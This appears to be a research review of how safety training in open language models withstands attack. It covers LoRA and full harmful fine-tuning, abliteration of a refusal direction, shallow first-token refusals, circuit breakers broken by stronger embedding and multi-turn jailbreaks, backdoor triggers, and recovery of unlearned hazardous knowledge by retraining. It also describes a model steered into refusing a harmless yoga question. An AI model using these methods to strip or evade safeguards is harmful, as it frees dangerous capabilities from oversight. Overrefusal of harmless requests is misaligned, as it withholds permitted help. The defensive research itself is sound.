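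For each attack, they kept the most harmful version of the model that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the results could be misleading. For example, one version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, but its accuracy on the test had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it would probably have been of little practical use.

For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials with LoRA on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so size did not protect them. A higher score does not always mean weaker safety training. The chat versions of Llama 3 tended to end up with higher scores than the base versions, but both refused about equally often, so the difference apparently arose because the chat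 versions wrote better answers.

The benchmark also compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for removing refusals. Averaged over the models, harmful fine-tuning scored 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA saves an attacker money without making the attack noticeably weaker. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a developer can weaken a model's refusals by accident.

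Hossain and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had hardened against tampering, and the defences mostly failed. One method, TAR, lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, the hardened model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, down from about 0.45 for the original. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

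Whether a defence appears to work depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Against a deliberately weakened attack, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, none of the defences in that comparison kept the score below 0.82. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. All these tests concern refusals, so methods that try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself need separate tests.

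### Removing refusals without training

The most popular tools for removing refusals in 2026 do no fine-tuning and instead build on a finding from interpretability research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and in each one found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled whether the model refused. When they erased this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

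The researchers could also make the change permanent by editing the weights, which required no examples of harmful answers and cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edit barely affected general ability. Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy fell more on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, from 61.8 to 59.5. Some TruthfulQA questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

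When each model had its developer's default instructions, the edit succeeded on 78% to 84% of the harmful requests in one standard set with three Qwen models, but on only 4% to 23% with three Llama 2 models. Without those instructions, the rates for Llama 2 were 61% to 80%.

The technique, now usually called abliteration, has spread quickly, according to press reports from May 2026. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by NPR, counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. A research consortium cited in the report says they outnumber the site's models whose safeguards were removed in other ways. A Financial Times investigation, republished as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, used a free tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama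 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The tool's developer told the newspaper that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Google described abliteration as a known problem for all open models.

These numbers are weak evidence about harm, because the models run on private computers where nobody can observe most of their use, and some of that use is legitimate, such as security research. But they do change what "easy to reverse" means, because someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals can often download one instead of modifying a model themselves. The downloaded model may have been made without LoRA.

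The refusal direction also matters for the comparison between LoRA and interpretability-based editing. Like the emoticon edit by Bushnaq and colleagues, the change that Arditi and colleagues made to each matrix has rank one. Their change also worked on harmful requests that they had not used to find the direction, which is some evidence that an edit to an internal mechanism can work broadly. However, they measured average success on sets of requests. An 80% success rate would be useful to an attacker removing refusals, but too low for a defender trying to constrain a model.

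Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. But steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused overall. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two other replies to the original finding. One identified families of directions that can each control refusal. The other separated a model's representation of harmfulness from its decision to refuse, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. A single direction may therefore be enough to disable refusals even if it does not fully explain them.

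### Thin changes over intact abilities

Fine-tuning that costs a few dollars can undo safety training that cost far more. One of several proposed explanations is that fine-tuning leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin layer that changes how the model uses them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this layer a wrapper in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had built those abilities in or taught them from artificial data.

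In one experiment, researchers trained a model mainly to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get every training example right by counting the a's and adding one, which would leave its old ability intact. When the fine-tuning used small training steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could also predict the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations.

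Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned language models that write short children's stories, trying to delete their ability to write plot twists. They later retrained the models to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen twists in its original training. One fine-tuned model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. The fine-tuned model was apparently recovering an ability that the control was learning for the first time.

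This fits the results on large models. Lermen and colleagues didn't have to teach Llama 2-Chat the subjects it had refused to discuss, and Arditi and colleagues removed refusals without showing the models any harmful answers. But even the small models did not always form a wrapper. Larger training steps sometimes changed the underlying computation, but only when the training data offered no shortcut, such as adding one to the number of a's. More thorough training may therefore change the underlying computation too. The explanation also does not depend on low rank, because a wrapper can form even when training can change every weight.

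### A pull back towards earlier training

The wrapper explains why an old behaviour is still available, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, try to explain why a model returns to it so readily. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. The model has limited capacity to fit both a huge amount of pretraining text (the general text it first learns from) and a much smaller amount of safety data. They argue that if a little new training disturbs the model, its fit to the safety data worsens much more than its fit to the pretraining text.

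They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the softer spring stretches further. For a model, the size of a dataset takes the place of the spring's stiffness:

size of pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ size of safety data × loss of fit to it

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen about 10,000 times as much. The derivation assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers list as the main limitation of their theory.

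One experiment saved several versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions use different target texts, so the loss might be lower simply because the earlier versions' outputs are easier to predict.

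Their other main experiment tested how quickly safety training wears off by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe than the others. This implies that adding more safety data of the same kind would not make the constraint last. Safety also declined faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

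A newer theory questions whether the pull is really towards pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculated how a small amount of further training changes the probability of an aligned answer, such as a refusal. Part of the change depends on the new data. The other part, which they call the rebound force, depends on the model's current state. In their simplest case, for one token, it is

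rebound = − p₊ Σ aᵢ² + p₋ Σ bᵢ²

Here p₊ is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned, and p₋ is the probability that it won't. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in aligned answers, and the bᵢ are the corresponding probabilities in answers that aren't aligned. A negative rebound makes the model less aligned.

Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9 and every refusal begins with the same word, while its other answers begin with any of ten equally likely words. The rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals also began with any of ten equally likely words, it would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. Uniform refusals are therefore much easier to undo than varied ones. Swapping the two kinds of answer changes the rebound to +0.89, so a model that nearly always misbehaves in the same narrow way is pushed back towards good behaviour just as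 strongly.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues supported this theory. Reversal happened from both aligned and misaligned states, and in their safety experiments it was stronger when the earlier training data was less varied. Models that had lost their safety training also relearned it faster than they had first learned it. The researchers trained all the models' parameters, so reversal doesn't require low-rank updates. A LoRA constraint trained on hundreds of near-identical refusals might still be very fragile, but under this theory the cause would be the refusals' lack of variety.

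### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mostly changes these opening tokens and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. The paper won one of three outstanding paper awards at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

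When base models without safety training were made to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only needs to make such an opening more likely.

They also compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned models tended to continue it, which helps explain why many adversarial prompts work.

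*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for this pattern. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, for a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Given most of the sentence "I cannot fulfill your request", it might predict the last word with probability 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. Training corrects large errors most, so it changes the opening much more than later tokens.

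Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of its answers most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When they limited how far fine-tuning could change the opening tokens, the attacks became less effective, which supports their explanation that the attacks work largely by changing those tokens. The limit is a useful defence only for companies that fine-tune models on behalf of customers, because anyone with the weights can train without it.

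Developers can make safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a multi-stage training method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the user's intent before deciding whether to answer, and the effect of safety training is spread over that assessment. Such models should be harder to trick by forcing the first words of an answer. Retraining is a harder test because an attacker with the weights can change the later tokens too.

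## Low-rank safety training tested on adversarial inputs: circuit breakers

Attackers can often get past refusal training using only prompts, partly because refusals tend to depend on the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found. Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, aim to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is writing it. Developers train them with LoRA, and several other research groups have since attacked them, so these attacks directly test how well a LoRA constraint withstands adversarial inputs.

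### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that attackers can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, but that the harmful answers all depend on similar activations inside the model. Circuit breakers therefore target the harmful outputs, while adversarial training tries to cover the inputs. The developer collects examples of harmful text and trains the model so that its activations on such text no longer resemble the ones that normally produce it. If the model still starts a harmful answer, it should lose the ability to continue it coherently.

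Training uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers, which the researchers generated using a model without safeguards. The second contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so its activations on the first set might have reflected a refusal. To prevent this, the researchers deleted the requests and kept only the answers. They also added refusals to the second set so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

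At each step, the researchers run the same text through the frozen original model and the version with adapters, then compare the activations at layers 10 and 20. For harmful text the loss is

L_harmful = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

h₀ is the original model's activations, h is the tuned model's, and cos is their cosine similarity. LoRA adapters start at zero, so the two sets of activations are identical at first and the loss is 1. The loss falls to 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original activations were (3, 4), then (4, −3) would give (3 × 4 − 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0. The maximum in the formula stops training from pushing the activations past a right angle.

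For ordinary text the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations:

L_ordinary = ‖h₀ − h‖

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_harmful + α(t/2T) L_ordinary

With α = 10, the value for Llama 3, the weight on disrupting harmful text falls from 10 to 5 over training, while the weight on preserving ordinary text rises from 0 to 5. Early training therefore concentrates on disrupting harmful text.

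Zou and colleagues put LoRA adapters on all the linear matrices in layers 0 to 20. Training ran for 150 steps of 16 examples each and took about 20 minutes on one GPU. They chose LoRA over changing the weights directly because they wanted training to be more stable and to preserve ordinary behaviour better.

The method borrows from interpretability research, since its loss applies to activations rather than to answers. But gradient descent finds whatever low-rank update makes the loss small, without anyone identifying the parts of the model that produce harmful text. The loss is an average over examples, and no step of the training searches for an attack.

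### The first results

Zou and colleagues tested two models on requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Attack | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Rewording by another language model | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
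| Added string of characters found by search | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Forced opening words | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altered input vectors | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Some of the largest improvements were against forced openings, where the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model has to continue. Qi and colleagues described this weakness, and a low-rank update largely removed it in this test.

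General ability hardly changed. Llama 3's average on six standard benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 68.3, and Mistral's stayed at 65.4. But Llama 3's refusals on 500 harmless requests from real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The researchers also tested a Mistral model that others had adversarially trained against searched character strings. That attack succeeded 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than the 11.2% against circuit breakers. The model's resistance did not carry over well to several other attacks. Rewording by another language model, for example, succeeded 59.9% of the time, and the average success rate across all ten settings was 31.7%.

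Circuit breakers were similarly limited by the subjects they were trained on. When the researchers trained a separate version on each of six categories of harm, each version worked best on its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

Averaging over attacks also understates the risk, because an attacker can try all ten methods on the same request and needs only one to work. Against Mistral, such an attacker would succeed on at least 23.3% of requests, the success rate of rewording alone.

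Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with a simpler method, a small classifier that monitors the model's activations and stops the answer if they look harmful. In five settings with Llama 3, the classifier cut average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, and circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the attacks were not designed to evade it.

### The same model under stronger attacks

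About a month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated one of these tests in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. The attack alters the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, so the input no longer has to correspond to real text. They thought the original success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% were suspiciously low, because an attack that can change these vectors by any amount should always succeed.

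They made three changes to the attack, without further tuning. The first two, a different search method and a more meaningful starting point, raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. The third was to check 20 answers per request during the search and count the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, which raised the rate to 100% on both models.

Part of the last increase comes from having more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98.8% of the time. Real attempts on the same request are not independent. Counting a request as a success if any attempt works is still reasonable, because an attacker can keep trying.

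The improved attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so its results cannot be used to tell which model is safer. They do show that the earlier score of 9.6% reflected the weakness of the earlier attack more than the robustness of the model. Schwinn and Geisler note that the attack is unrealistic against a model behind a company's interface, where users can send only text. It matters mainly for open-weight models, where an attacker could also retrain the model or remove its refusal direction.

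Later tests used only text. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), skilled people attacked four defences over several turns of conversation. Against every defence, they succeeded more often than any of six automated attacks. A successful attack on circuit breakers took them 13.9 minutes on average.

One of the four defences was Cygnet, a Llama 3 model in which Zou and colleagues combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. In their own tests, the attack success rate was 0% in nine of ten settings. The human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. They also succeeded more often against Cygnet than against plain circuit breakers, although Cygnet was more robust to automated attacks. Ranking defences by their robustness to automated attacks may therefore give the wrong order for human attacks.

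Conversations are a weak point partly because Zou and colleagues focused on single requests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes automated conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually. A grading model scored 54.2% of them as successful against the Llama 3 circuit breaker, whereas Zou and colleagues reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. The grading model made mistakes, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand and confirmed that they worked. The two percentages come from different sets of requests, but that difference and the grading errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

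Newer adapters can reduce this weakness. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a large set of multi-turn attacks succeeded on 62.1% of attempts against Llama-3.1-8B and on 18.1% after the researchers added X-Boundary, a fine-tuned defence adapter. The test allowed one attempt per request, so a persistent attacker would probably do better than 18.1%.

### Why an attack score is a lower bound

These results follow a simple rule. For each harmful request i, let wᵢ be 1 if some allowed input obtains a harmful answer and 0 if none does. The worst-case failure rate is the average of the wᵢ. A tester, who cannot try every allowed input, can only record mᵢ, which is 1 if one of the attacks on a fixed list works. Every successful attack is itself an allowed input, so

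mᵢ ≤ wᵢ for every request, and average of mᵢ ≤ average of wᵢ

Testing an additional attack can raise the measured attack success rate but never lower it, and does not change the true rate. The Llama 3 circuit breaker had the same weights when its measured rate was 9.6% and when it was 100%. A low measured rate therefore means either that the constraint is strong or that the attacks are weak, and the rate alone is not enough to determine which.

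The rule applies separately to each set of allowed inputs. The 100% score is for arbitrary input vectors. Ordinary text is only a special case of these, so the score doesn't prove that every request has a text that would succeed. For text alone, the human and multi-turn results show only that the true rate is much higher than the first tests suggested.

Testing too few requests can also hide failures. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) trained circuit breakers on Llama-2-7B-Chat, again with LoRA, and attacked them with a program that generates meaningless strings of characters. The attack failed on all 100 requests in the test set, but succeeded on 10 when tried on all 520 requests in AdvBench. With a true rate of 10 in 520, a random sample of 100 requests would contain no successful attacks about 14% of the time.

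A measured rate can also be too high, because the program that grades the answers may count harmless ones as harmful. The result can depend heavily on the grader. In the work on latent adversarial training described below, one grader counted 8.9% of reworded requests to the unmodified Llama 3 model as successful, while another counted 54.0%. The measured rate is a lower bound only if the grader is right, so Schwinn and Geisler checked samples by hand. They found one error among 20 answers that their grader had marked harmful and three among 20 it had marked harmless.

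### Training against the worst internal change

A developer can train a model directly for good worst-case performance. Adversarial training on text is slow because each training step needs a search through possible prompts. Latent adversarial training instead uses gradients to search through small changes to the model's activations.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used triples of a harmful prompt x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. Let f(x) be the activations that the prompt produces in a layer. The search looks for a change δ that makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely:

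minimise over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: − log P(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(c | f(x) + δ))

Training then adjusts the model's weights θ for the opposite result, with the change still in place:

minimise over θ: − log P(c | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(r | f(x) + δ)) + loss on ordinary prompts

This is the scheme of Mądry and colleagues, except that the change is made inside the model rather than to its input. The limit ε is necessary because a large enough change could make almost any model produce almost anything. The researchers applied changes to four layers at once, only at prompt positions. For Llama 3, the loss on ordinary prompts was a KL penalty.

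The next table shows attack success rates (%) on Llama-3-8B. The method in the last column also uses adversarial training on the input vectors, so its results do not isolate the effect of changes in deeper layers.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewording by another language model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Forced opening words | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
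| Added string of characters found by search | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus a searched string | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone eliminated failures on plain requests but did not reduce failures on reworded ones. Adversarial training reduced both, but it also slightly reduced general ability, lowering the MMLU knowledge score from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, this adversarial training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than adversarial training on text.

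Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the Llama 3 version. Latent adversarial training was also one of the four defences that the human testers beat, though each success took 17.3 minutes on average, somewhat longer than with circuit breakers. A model that resists small changes to its activations may still fail on some prompts, because these could change the activations by more than ε or in ways that the search never found.

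An experiment with backdoors shows the difference between average and worst case more clearly. A backdoor is a secret phrase that switches off a model's safe behaviour. The testers knew the phrase but the training did not use it, so they could measure performance on an input they already knew to be very bad. They scored answers with a separate model that rates harmlessness, where higher is better. For one of the five backdoors, ordinary preference training raised the score from 1.48 to 4.13 on normal prompts, but only from −6.95 to −1.27 with the secret phrase. Latent adversarial training scored slightly lower on normal prompts, at 3.92, but much higher with the phrase, at 2.78.

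These results show the effect of training on a worst-case loss, but not necessarily at low rank, because Sheshadri and colleagues specify LoRA, at rank 64, only for some experiments on removing knowledge. In one of them, a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 62.5% to 37.4% after a standard removal method, and to 26.9% when they added latent adversarial training. Guessing would give 25%. Other researchers have since used LoRA for adversarial training against jailbreaks, so models can evidently be trained on a worst-case loss at low rank. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), for example, also uses rank 64.

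### Ordinary refusals at rank one

Most LoRA safety training is simpler than this. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) aimed to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, refuse harmful requests without getting worse at mathematics, science and code. Full fine-tuning on refusals made three models safer but damaged their reasoning. LoRA made them about equally safe and left their reasoning close to the original level. On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 was enough, and adapters on 16 middle layers did nearly as well as adapters on all 48.

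Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety on plain harmful requests. They left out jailbreaks, arguing that these usually call for other defences, such as filters. Their result is therefore about average-case performance, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

Their theory does suggest how rank could matter under attack. They study a linear model in which safety is one task and reasoning another, and prove that the remaining loss on the safety task after LoRA training satisfies

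loss ≥ C × max(0, 1 − r/d)

C is the loss of a model that has learned nothing about the task, r is the rank, and d measures how many directions the task needs. It is defined as d = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the task's matrix. If one direction dominates, d is close to 1 and rank 1 may be enough. If four directions matter equally, d is 4 and a rank-1 update leaves at least three quarters of the loss.

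The work of Arditi and colleagues suggests that refusing plain requests may need only about one direction. Resisting many kinds of jailbreak may need more, in which case a rank-1 adapter would not be enough. Nobody has measured how many directions that task needs, and a real language model is not linear, so this is only a reason to test higher ranks under attack.

In the same theory, if the rank is higher than the task needs, the surplus damages the original ability, and the damage is worse if that ability depends on few directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that this may explain why LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness when they tested it on a small model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason.

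### Rules about who may know what

Some constraints depend on who is asking. For example, a company's assistant may disclose an employee's salary only to the employee, a supervisor or the personnel department. In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on 30,897 correct answers to questions of this kind. They then tested two Qwen3 models on 10,500 new questions about invented employees. Some questions came from users with no right to the data, some of whom lied to get it. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

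| User | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled to the data | 96.0 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| Supervisor, also entitled | 92.4 | 88.7 | 98.8 | 84.5 |
| Malicious | 14.5 | 56.7 | 21.9 | 50.1 |
| Lying | 0.9 | 33.9 | 4.4 | 15.3 |

LoRA helped a great deal, and the 8-billion-parameter model did better on malicious and lying users than any of the seven untuned models in the comparison. But it still failed with two thirds of the lying users, even though nobody had searched for the most effective lies. The training also lowered accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 76.9% to 67.6% and made both models less willing to answer supervisors.

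A company could not rely on such a model to protect salary data, and would do better not to retrieve it for users who lack permission to see it. Fazlija and colleagues did not train a version with full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether rank contributed to the failures.

They also prove a limit that holds against every attacker, which no attack score can provide. It applies to models trained with differential privacy, a method that restricts how much any one record can affect the result. An attacker's advantage over guessing is then at most

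(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

In this formula, ε and δ describe how strict the privacy is. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the advantage is at most 0.46 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). But the proof concerns records in the training data, and the assistant in their scenario reads salaries from documents retrieved for each question, so the guarantee doesn't cover the leaks their experiment measured.

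### Is low rank to blame?

To test whether low rank causes poor worst-case performance, researchers would need to train the same constraint at low rank and at full rank, then attack both versions. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers and tested them on three other collections of jailbreaks. They used two training methods, one that imitates refusals and one that learns from preferences between a safe and a harmful answer. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

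| Training | Jailbreak success | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Refusals, full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Refusals, LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Refusals and ordinary data, full fine-tuning | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Preferences, full fine-tuning | 16.0 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
| Preferences, LoRA | 29.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 |

On the same safety data, full fine-tuning led to lower jailbreak success than LoRA in all 18 comparisons across models, methods and test collections. Taken alone, this result supports the commenter's charge, but full fine-tuning also did more damage to the models. Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge score fell from 54.5 to 9.3 after full fine-tuning on refusals. Models trained this way also often refused harmless instructions, so their low jailbreak rates are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear.

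Mou and colleagues added ordinary data to full fine-tuning on refusals to limit the damage. On all three models, this did worse against jailbreaks than LoRA without such data, so they recommend LoRA as the better compromise. This comparison is not like-for-like either, because the two methods were trained on different data.

The preference-trained Qwen models are the best evidence that LoRA itself reduces robustness somewhat. Both kept nearly all their knowledge, yet jailbreaks succeeded almost twice as often on the LoRA version as on the fully fine-tuned one. But full fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score by about five points and LoRA did not lower it at all, so the LoRA run may have changed the model less. Better-matched training settings might have closed the gap. With one of the prompt classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained, the difference between the two methods disappeared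 once both learning rates came from the same search. In their experiments, training a LoRA model to give a reason after its verdict also raised accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt by 4 points, while training it to add a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help.

The choice of training attacks also had a large effect when the training method stayed the same. Mou and colleagues split the 15 types of jailbreak in their training data into three groups and trained with LoRA, adding one group at a time. Jailbreak success on Qwen fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%. Much of the weakness after the first round therefore came from jailbreak types that had not yet been added to the training data.

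All of these tests used fixed collections of prompts, so they give only lower bounds on worst-case failure rates, and they may underestimate those rates by different amounts for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Attacks designed for each trained model could change how the methods rank. There is good evidence that particular LoRA constraints, including circuit breakers, perform poorly in the worst case, but nobody has isolated low rank as the cause.

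## Removed knowledge and retraining: ordinary fine-tuning against localised edits

A model that refuses questions about dangerous viruses may still contain the information needed to answer them, so an attacker who removes the refusals can get that information. Unlearning is further training intended to remove certain facts or skills from a model while keeping the rest. If it worked completely, an attacker would have to teach the model the removed material again from scratch. Retraining can therefore test whether an edit removed knowledge or only hid it, and researchers have applied this test to both ordinary fine-tuning and edits guided by interpretability.

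### How the retraining test works

To make a model unlearn something, developers prepare a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should behave as before. One simple method, gradient difference, reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

loss = − (prediction loss on forget set) + α × (prediction loss on retain set)

Lowering this loss makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, and α sets the weight on preserving the rest of its knowledge. Another common method, RMU, disturbs the activations in a few layers when the input is about the unwanted subject. Both can sharply lower a model's score on questions about that subject. But a low score could mean either that the facts are gone or that they are still in the weights and the model no longer produces them.

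Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Suppose a model should forget that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They train the unlearned model on some of the removed facts, then ask it about the others. The facts have to be independent of one another. For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain.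 If the model's answers about the other facts improve, the knowledge was probably still there.

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 four-choice questions, and only 30 after unlearning. An attacker trains both versions on 400 other removed facts. The original still gets 80 of the 100 right, and the unlearned version now gets 72. Deeb and Roger measure the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original after the same retraining

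which here is 72/80, or 90%. A model that had truly lost the facts would still guess about 25 answers correctly, so its recovery rate would be about 31%, not zero.

### What came back after ordinary unlearning

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three collections of facts it had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. They tried to remove the facts with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, adjusting each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. For each collection, they then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others.

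Retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy in every case, and the underlying scores had margins of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

The exception was a set of random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed most of the information. RMU again left most of it recoverable. In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining recovered the birthdays after all three methods, but some invented names had appeared twice with different dates. Many unlearning tests use invented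 facts taught this way, which may make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

As with jailbreak tests, a failed retraining attack is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case by teaching the birthdays to the first half of the layers and then training only the second half to hide some of them. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

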